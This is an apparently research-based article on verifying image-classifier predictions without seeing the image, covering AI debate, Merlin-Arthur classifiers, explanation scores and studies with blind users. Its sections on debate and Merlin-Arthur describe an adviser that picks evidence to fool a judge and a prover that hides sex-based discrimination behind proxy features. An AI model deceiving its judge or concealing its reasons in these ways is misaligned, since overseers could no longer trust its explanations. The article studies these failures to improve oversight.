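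Someone who played several games described on a forum where the pixel check works and where it fails. It works for the shape of a pupil, because the cat's defender draws a tall box around the pupil and the dog's defender draws a square one, so they must disagree about whether at least one pixel is part of it. It hardly works for whiskers, because a pale pixel could be a whisker, white fur or a reflection. It also can't verify general facts about animals. The player once won by pointing out that the animal had a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs never have, but a judge who didn't know this could not have told it from an invented fact.

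### Reciting the whole image

Another objection in the same discussion was that the debaters don't need to argue about eyes. Each could list the colour of every pixel and then name one pixel in the other's list for the judge to check. The liar's list must contain an error, and the honest debater knows where it is, but the liar can find none in the honest list. After two checks, the judge knows which list to believe and has the complete photograph.

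Debaters can therefore convey as much about an image by describing it as by showing it. The rules limit how many pixels they can prove, but not how many they can describe, and the judge can believe the unproven descriptions because an opponent knows where to check them. Showing only two pixels does not protect a private photograph if the debaters may say whatever they like.

The reply in the discussion was that the method assumes debaters can talk at length but the judge can make few checks, whereas in practice the judge's time is limited. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, listening to one pixel per second would take almost 14 hours per debater. Reciting the pixels also explains little, because a judge who paints them onto a grid will recognise the dog unaided, just like someone who looks at a highlighted photograph. An argument such as "The pupil is round, and a cat's would be a slit"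 takes seconds and gives a reason, but the judge has to trust the step from the pupil to the label.

The check also depends on the debaters describing pixels with exact numbers. If they use only colour words, a liar can call thousands of light grey pixels "medium grey", and revealing any one of them will show only a small error.

### Four cells out of 36

Irving and colleagues compared debate with random pixels, and a follow-up experiment in 2026 compared it with a single adviser. The researchers divided small pictures into 36 cells and let the judge see four. The single adviser commits to whichever label, true or false, it can make the judge most confident about, and reveals the four cells that support it best. In a debate, the first debater commits to a label, the second tries to lower the judge's confidence in it, and each reveals two cells. Both the adviser and the debaters find their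 best moves by exhaustive search.

The judge, a small network, first learned to classify from random cells and then stayed fixed. The table gives the percentage of right labels for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with debaters who alternated single cells:

| Source of the label | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, four random cells | 60.6 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
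| Single adviser (the judge always agrees) | 90.4 | 72.6 | 40.9 |
| First debater | 95.3 | 79.6 | 47.8 |
| Judge, after the debate | 89.9 | 77.4 | 42.9 |
| Judge, averaged over every choice of four cells | 93.5 | 79.4 | 49.1 |
| Classifier with the whole picture | 99.2 | 90.5 | 70.9 |

The first party labels images more honestly when it has an opponent. On these three sets and altered versions of them, the first debater's label was right more often than the adviser's, by 5 to 23 percentage points. The adviser's label became less reliable as its search improved, because a better search finds more selections that fool the judge.

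The averaged judge, which covers all 58,905 possible selections, did about as well as the first debater, although nobody chose its evidence. The researchers suspect that the opponent mainly keeps the first debater away from the rare selections that mislead the judge. But the averaged judge uses the whole picture, so it can't help a reader who can't see the picture. That reader is in the same position as the judge after the debate. On clothing and photographs, the judge did better after the debate than with an adviser, but on digits it did slightly worse.

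Another test shows that a one-sided selection proves little. A program chose the four cells that best supported the label the classifier had given the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, the judge was right 70.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the classifier, and it probably accepted most of the classifier's mistakes too. If the classifier labels a goat "dog", an explainer that only defends the classifier can probably find a few patches that make a reader agree.

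The advantage of debate disappeared when the judge could adapt. The researchers trained new judges on the games and gave them the first party's label as well as the cells. On MNIST, these judges were right 94.4% of the time with a single adviser and 88.3% to 94.1% with various forms of debate. They had mostly learned to believe the label. This worked because training penalized the judges for misplaced trust, which gave the adviser less to gain from lying. However, such an explanation gives a reader little more than the label.

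The experiment used tiny pictures, small networks as judges and no language, so it doesn't show how debates in words about full photographs would turn out. Studies of debates about written stories give mixed results. According to *Arguing for the truth*, Michael and colleagues found that judges who could not read the story were significantly more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Earlier studies had found no benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) says Michael and colleagues attribute the difference to their judges having no access to the story, being able to question the debaters and deciding when to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the benefit vanished when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. It also reports that when a judge has the same information as the debaters,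 debate does not significantly outperform asking the judge directly.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) also uses an opponent, but its judge receives evidence from only one side at a time. The names Merlin and Arthur come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power checks the claims of a powerful prover. Here, Arthur is a classifier that receives a small part of an image and outputs a label or "don't know". Merlin selects the part most likely to produce the right label, and Morgana selects the part most likely to produce a wrong one. Arthur receives no information about which of them made the selection.

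Suppose the labels are "boat" and "island", and every picture contains both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can settle on a code like the one L2X learned, in which sea stands for "boat" and sky for "island". Morgana breaks this code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur output "island". Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin then has to send part of the boat.

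Two measurements show how well this has worked. Completeness is how often Arthur gives the right label for Merlin's selections. Soundness is how often Arthur avoids a wrong label for Morgana's, by being right or answering "don't know". Both are necessary, since an Arthur that always answers "don't know" has perfect soundness but never gives a right label.

### How much the selected pixels say

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that high completeness and soundness force Merlin's selections to be informative. They first define precision. Take Merlin's selection from one image, find every possible image that contains exactly the same pixels, and calculate the share with the same label as the first. Precision is the average of this share over all images. If ε_c is the completeness error and ε_s the soundness error, each measured on the label where it is larger, then

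precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the ratio of the more common label to the rarer one, and κ and α depend on the data and on Morgana's skill. The average information that a selection gives about the label is then at least

H − H_b(precision) bits,

where H is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose half of the images show dogs and half show goats, so H = 1 bit. Suppose also that Arthur fails on 5% of Merlin's selections, Morgana fools Arthur on 2% of images, and κ, α and B are all 1. Precision is then at least 0.95 − 0.02/0.97 = 0.93, and the selections carry at least 0.63 bits of the 1 bit needed to tell a dog from a goat.

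This precision is an average, so it is less informative about any one prediction. An average of 0.93 implies only that at least 80% of Merlin's selections have a precision above about 0.65.

κ matters most, and nobody knows its value for complex images. It measures how far a group of features is concentrated in a few images with one label but spread over many with the other. In Wäldchen and colleagues' example, the first label covers six pictures of one fish each and one picture of six fruits. The second covers six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of all six fish. If Merlin sends a fish for the first label and a fruit for the second, Arthur will be right about 12 of the 14 pictures. Yet each particular fish appears once under each label, so it doesn't indicate the label on its own. In this example κ is 6. With the same κ, the guaranteed precision in the case of the dogs and goats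 would drop to 0.84 and the information to 0.36 bits.

Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even where such groups of features exist, they would be hard for Merlin to find. The factor α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on images where Morgana could use one of Merlin's features. If Morgana is weak, α is small and the guarantee is poor. The proof also assumes that each image has exactly one of two labels.

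They tested the bound on MNIST with pairs of digits, where small selections recur often enough to measure precision directly. For example, thirteen images contained the same few pixels that Merlin selected from one 4, and all thirteen were 4s. The measured precision was always above the bound they calculated by treating κ and α as small constants. The bound was close for large selections and loose for very small ones.

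Wäldchen and colleagues also tested whether the system could hide the reason for its decisions. They trained it on census records to accept only men, let Merlin send one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for sending "sex". Without a soundness requirement, Merlin signalled men with "education" and women with "working hours", so the discrimination continued unseen. When they required high soundness, Merlin sent "sex" again despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped this but also reduced accuracy to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate.

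A debate does not give the same guarantee, because the judge receives both sides' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues construct data in which each image has two features and each feature is equally common under both labels, so no feature alone indicates the label. But if Merlin always sends the smaller of the two, Arthur can work out the right label whatever Morgana adds. A judge who is always right in a debate may therefore be relying on a convention about which feature each side sends.

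### Concepts instead of pixels

Merlin-Arthur classifiers work poorly on larger images, and a few scattered pixels mean little to a reader. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pixels with concepts. For photographs, CLIP scores the image against a fixed vocabulary of phrases. Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 of these scores, and Arthur, a small neural network, predicts the label from one of the two selections. After training, only Merlin and Arthur remain in use.

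They compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50, concept bottleneck models and a Merlin-Arthur classifier that uses pixels. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and COCOLogic's labels follow logical rules about which objects a photograph contains.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Concept bottleneck, linear | 75.4% | 68.6% | 58.8% |
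| Concept bottleneck, non-linear | 79.3% | 69.0% | 70.1% |
| Merlin-Arthur with pixels | 15.3% | 35.1% | 42.6% |
| Neural Concept Verifier | 83.3% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Its soundness | 99.99% | 99.94% | 97.87% |

Switching from pixels to concepts clearly makes the method work. Its lead over ResNet-50 on two of the three datasets is harder to interpret, because CLIP had already been trained on a vast collection of captioned images. The bottleneck models received a sparser version of CLIP's concept scores, which may have hurt their performance.

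Turan and colleagues treat the theory as motivation and don't calculate the bound on information for these results. That would require many images with exactly the same selected scores, and CLIP's continuous scores almost never repeat. The explanations are also long. For a photograph of a coffee mug, a reader would have to take in 32 phrases and their scores. Turan and colleagues' printed example lists only the five concepts that Merlin chose most often across 32 images, so it describes the label more than any one photograph.

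Morgana is also a weaker opponent than the debater in the cat-or-dog game, who has the photograph. If CLIP mistakes a curled leaf for a floppy ear, that debater can point to the leaf, but Merlin and Morgana cannot, because both receive the wrong score.

Morgana also cannot expose a misleading pattern that holds throughout the data. If every dog in the data stands on a lawn and no goat does, Morgana has no photograph of a goat from which to send the lawn, so Merlin can send "lawn" for every dog with perfect completeness and soundness. Turan and colleagues tested the effect of such a pattern with computer-generated scenes in which one class always contained a grey cube during training but not in the final test. When no training scenes lacked the pattern, the system's accuracy was 5.2 points lower on scenes without it than on scenes with it, compared with a drop of 3.7 points for the non-linear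 bottleneck model. When 5% of the training scenes lacked the pattern, the drops were 0.7 and 2.3 points, respectively.

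## People deciding whether to believe a prediction they cannot check

A blind person who photographs a can with a phone app usually gets one answer, can't look at the photograph to check it, and has no opposing explainer to challenge it. Seeing AI, Lookout, Envision and TapTapSee all use AI to recognise objects, and Lookout and TapTapSee each have more than 500,000 downloads on Android.

### Readers who never have the image

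Choudhury (2026) points out in *The Perceptual Gap* that a heatmap is useless to someone who can see neither the photograph nor the colours laid over it. Prototypes, which explain a label by showing image patches, have the same problem. Apps for blind users tend to offer a confidence percentage, which explains little. Words work better because a phone can read them aloud and a braille display can show them, although speech is slow.

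A blind reader can check some words with other senses. Someone standing next to the dog can feel its ears and collar, but not that the collar is red. Choudhury notes that people can verify the background of a picture taken in their own home but not of one taken outdoors. An app could therefore mention the checkable details first, but if it mentioned only those, it might leave out the colour or background that f used.

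There is very little research on this. Choudhury searched four leading venues in accessibility and human-computer interaction and found 1,092 papers that mentioned both accessibility and machine learning. Of these, 147 also mentioned explanation or interpretation, but only five were relevant. Five more came from elsewhere. Choudhury left out terms such as "trust" and "uncertainty" because they returned too many papers to check, so the search may have missed some relevant work.

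### Blaming the photograph

In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report interviews with only six people so far, all in the United States, who use screen readers and generative AI tools. The participants adjusted their trust to the stakes. One would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi.

When an app made a mistake, participants often blamed themselves for the lighting, the distance or the camera angle. One called it "garbage in, garbage out". They are sometimes right, but a blind user gets no feedback on the photograph and so can't tell a bad picture from a bad prediction. As a result, users don't suspect a classifier that fails on good pictures. Sakib and colleagues want interfaces to report problems with the input explicitly. For our dog, the app could add that the picture is sharp and shows the whole animal.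 A low confidence score can't replace this information, because it could result from a blurred photograph or from a clear photograph of an unusual dog.

Participants also complained about descriptions that covered the whole scene when they had asked about one item. They wanted a short answer first, with the option to hear more, and they liked being able to ask follow-up questions. One recalled asking whether a shirt was really red, after which the AI changed its answer to maroon. Sakib and colleagues see this as a way for users to contest an output, but it is a weak check because the user still didn't know which colour was right.

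The participants had developed better checks of their own. One scans the barcode and compares the result with the AI's description. Another takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes an answer that recurs. For money or documents, a third calls a human volunteer instead of using the AI. The barcode is a good check because it doesn't depend on image recognition. Repeated photographs protect only against errors that vary from picture to picture. If an app mislabels one picture in five and the errors are independent, it will be wrong three times in a row less than 1% of the time. But if it mistakes a bottle for something else because of its shape, it may do so from every angle.

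### Scoring the explanation

He and colleagues try to give such users a warning when an explanation is unreliable. Their Visual Fidelity score, the share of "yes" answers when a second model checks the explanation's details against the image, was 0.50 for the "noon" explanation. But an explanation can be entirely true and still not settle the question, so they add a second score, Contrastiveness:

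1. Mask every answer option in E, so that words such as "noon" can't give the prediction away.
2. Combine the question with each option to make a sentence, such as "The photo reflects noon".
3. Use an entailment model, which estimates how likely one text is to imply another, to get the probability p_j that the masked explanation implies sentence j.
4. Divide the probability for the predicted answer, p₀, by the total for all the answers:

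Contr(E) = p₀ / Σ p_j.

In the clock example, the probabilities are 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, 0.01 for morning and almost 0 for dawn, so contrastiveness is 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. The explanation mentions a clock but not the time on it, so it supports "afternoon" nearly as well as "noon". Three older scores, based only on the text, were between 0.88 and 1.00 for this explanation. Multiplying the two new scores gives 0.50 × 0.57, or about 0.29, which is low enough to make a reader suspicious.

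Masking the answers in an explanation can also remove the evidence, as with the yellow-bellied flycatcher. A model asked about the colour of some trousers correctly answered "pink" and explained that the man was wearing pink pyjamas. The explanation scored 1.00 on Visual Fidelity but only 0.07 on Contrastiveness, probably because the sentence no longer mentions a colour once "pink" is masked.

Neither score measures whether an explanation is faithful, that is, whether the reasons it gives produced the prediction. In most of the experiments, the model wrote its explanation after answering, and nobody tested whether it was faithful. A model could predict "dog" because of the lawn, and the explanation "floppy ears and a collar" would still get a perfect Visual Fidelity score if both were visible in the image.

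### A study with the images withheld

To test whether the scores help people, He and colleagues showed participants a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the image. Participants judged whether the answer was right or wrong, or chose "unsure". The answers came from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small vision-language model, and exactly half of them were right. In each condition, 30 participants judged ten answers each. They earned ten cents for each correct judgement and lost ten cents for each incorrect one.

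These are the results for A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs that require common sense:

| Shown with the explanation | Unsure | Accuracy when not unsure | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7% | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Random number | 14.3% | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual Fidelity | 7.3% | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 9.0% | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
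| Both scores | 10.7% | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Product of the scores | 9.3% | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

With the explanation alone, people believed three in every five wrong answers. Showing the product of the scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. This accuracy gain excludes "unsure" responses. If we count those as failures to judge correctly, accuracy rises by 9.7 points, from 54.0% to 63.7%.

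The random number contained no information, but it still reduced belief in wrong answers by 10 points, about two-thirds of the product's effect. People apparently became more suspicious of every answer, since they also rejected more right answers and were unsure more often. The product did better because people also rejected fewer right answers, which general suspicion can't explain.

In a separate experiment, explanations shown without scores made people much more willing to judge an answer, but hardly more accurate. Participants first saw only the question and the answer, and were unsure 63% to 86% of the time, depending on the group. After they read the explanation, this fell to between 17% and 38%. Those who made a judgement were right about 60% of the time on average at both stages.

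The label on the score made little difference. Participants' accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 70.2% whether He and colleagues presented the product as a measure of visual accuracy, of how well the explanation ruled out other answers, or of "AI confidence". Participants seem to have used the number as a general estimate of reliability. Replacing the Visual Fidelity number with a short list of which details the second model had and hadn't confirmed raised accuracy from 62.9% to 68.6%. The list also shows readers which part of the explanation to doubt. A similar list for Contrastiveness, naming the other answers the explanation supported, lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 61.3%.

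### Who checks the checker?

GPT-4o wrote and answered the verification questions in this study. It is far more accurate on A-OKVQA than LLaVA, the model it was checking (91.0% against 69.6%), so a user with access to GPT-4o would do better to ask it the original question. Visual Fidelity was also less informative when GPT-4o checked its own explanations. GPT-4o's right answers scored on average only 0.085 higher than its wrong ones, compared with 0.181 higher for LLaVA's. Three annotators reviewed 210 of the questions and judged about 95% of the verifier's answers correct.

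The study also left out an obvious alternative, the model's own confidence, which any image classifier can supply. On A-OKVQA, the average gap between LLaVA's confidence and its accuracy was 0.046, compared with 0.164 for the product of the scores, though the product separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from many disciplines, LLaVA's confidence was much less reliable, with a gap of 0.356 compared with 0.144 for the product. But the study didn't include MMMU-Pro, so we don't know whether people would have done just as well with a confidence score.

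Results were weaker on VizWiz, which contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The table shows how much higher the product of the scores was, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones:

| Model | A-OKVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.320 | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.315 | 0.082 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | −0.082 |

The last two VizWiz figures are not statistically significant. He and colleagues mainly attribute GPT-4o's result to the dataset's narrow reference answers. GPT-4o described one photograph as "downtown Toronto", which counted as wrong because the reference answers were more like "tall buildings". An annotator reviewed 20 GPT-4o answers that had high Visual Fidelity but were marked wrong, and accepted 12. The annotator accepted only five of 20 for Qwen, so the explanation is less convincing for that model.

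VizWiz has no answer options, so GPT-4o generated three wrong answers to make it possible to calculate Contrastiveness. It used the correct answer to do this, which an app for blind users would not have. In the VizWiz part of the user study, participants saw only Visual Fidelity. Showing the score as a number raised their accuracy from 59.4% to 64.7%, and showing the list of confirmed and unconfirmed details raised it to 69.1%.

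Nobody has yet tested the scores with blind and low-vision people, their intended users, though He and colleagues call for extensive testing with them. The participants in their study were native English speakers with university degrees, recruited through an online platform. They had no other information about the image, whereas a blind person may be holding the object, know where it came from, or be able to take another picture.

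### Predicting what the classifier will do

In that study, a good explanation of a wrong answer makes people reject that answer. Simulatability instead tests whether people can predict the classifier's output, right or wrong. If f labels a goat "dog", a reader passes by saying "dog". An explanation can make this easy by giving away the label, as we saw with leakage-adjusted simulatability.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by asking people to predict the model's output for other inputs. Suppose a language model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. People will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled them about the model, whether or not they believe that all birds can fly.

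Let C be a set of new inputs for which people can infer an output from the explanation, and let h(x′) be the output they infer for input x′. The explanation gets two scores:

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x′) = f(x′)],

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of inputs in C.

Precision is the share of inferences that are right. Generality is higher when the explanation applies to a wider variety of inputs.

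The same test would suit an image classifier whose photographs we can't show, because we can describe the changes in words. Suppose E is "floppy ears and a long muzzle", but f actually relied on the lawn. Someone with the photograph makes four versions of it and runs f on each:

| Change to the photograph | Reader expects | f outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the collar | Dog | Dog |
| Replace the lawn with sand | Dog | Goat |
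| Cover the ears and muzzle | Not dog | Dog |
| Replace the dog with a goat | Not dog | Dog |

Precision is 1/4, which exposes an explanation that passes every test except faithfulness, the kind described in the first section as the most worrying. The reader never needs to see the photograph, but whoever edits it must avoid leaving traces that affect f.

Chen and colleagues tested only text. On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how convincing people found an explanation. Different annotators' ratings of convincingness correlated with one another at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't account for the near-zero correlation with precision. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do nothing to help them predict its behaviour.

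### Readers who did see the image

Studies in which people saw the photographs show how much the image matters. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 people learn to predict a classifier's labels. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, heatmaps. One group got heatmaps unrelated to the classifier. Participants then predicted the labels for seven new photographs without heatmaps, so the heatmaps couldn't reveal the answers. A heatmap's "utility" is the accuracy of participants who trained with it divided by the accuracy of those who trained without any explanation, combined over the three rounds.

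| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, as in LIME's experiment with snow. After the third round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted its output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without heatmaps. For the foxes, none of the six methods in the study helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image matters but not which feature of that part. Snow is easy to tell from grass, but a highlighted ear doesn't show whether its shape, width or colour mattered. They also found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike,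 which supports this explanation.

They also compared how useful each method was to people with its score on the deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful, and perhaps slightly less so. A good deletion score therefore can't replace a test with people.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked 950 people whether a classifier's predictions were right, rather than what it would predict. Most photographs showed birds that participants were unlikely to know, and the species names were hidden. When shown Grad-CAM heatmaps, people accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Someone who doesn't know the species is in a similar position to He and colleagues' participants, because seeing the bird doesn't help them check the label.

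In a harder task, people saw heatmaps for four possible labels and had to pick the right one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier's prediction was correct and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also struggled with BagNet, a classifier that adds up the heat in each label's map and predicts the label with the highest total. Participants only had to find the map with the most heat, but they did so for 50.4% of correct predictions and 30.0% of wrong ones.

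*HIVE* also tested two classifiers that explain their predictions with prototypes, and the results were similarly poor. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this part of the study for hiding the strength of each match and for sorting the prototypes by class, since many of these classifiers don't work that way. It also objects to asking people for finely graded ratings of vague concepts. The objection about match strength and sorting doesn't apply to the heatmap results.

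People still wanted explanations despite poor performance. Participants in *HIVE* wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones, before they would switch to it.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in place of human readers. Chen and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-4's judgments about what an explanation implied matched people's nearly as well as people's matched each other's. On the yes/no questions, agreement was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 among people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

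In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a serious problem with a different version of the test. Their stand-in readers learned about a text classifier from explanations, usually with examples of its predictions, and then predicted its output for new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts, so a stand-in that ignored it and always gave each text's correct label would score 50%.

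On several datasets, stand-ins scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. To score that high, they had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors, which may have happened because both models misclassified the same ambiguous texts. Adding explanations usually brought only small gains. One method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it, but the stand-ins' average scores were the same with both. Poché and colleagues conclude that the stand-ins were probably solving the classification task themselves, although they don't claim that the explanations had no effect.

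An earlier remedy was to replace class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a stand-in had to learn what each class meant. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that gave only the original class name. It beat all the real concept methods because it revealed which class was which. Removing the name would not fully solve the problem, since synonyms can also reveal the class.

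These results are compatible with the good agreement between GPT-4 and people because the tasks differed. GPT-4 had to infer what a given explanation implied about a new question, and could answer that it implied nothing. Poché and colleagues' stand-ins had to apply what they had learned from explanations to new texts, which they could often classify without that information. Their experiments used models of up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

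A stand-in that can't see the photograph can't classify the dog on its own, but an explanation consisting of the word "dog" would still reveal f's label. Poché and colleagues recommend always including such an explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's errors. We can do both for a withheld photograph by asking the stand-in what f would output for altered versions of it. Given only the word "dog", the stand-in will expect f to output "dog" whether the animal is on grass or on sand. It would expect something else only if the explanation mentioned the lawn.
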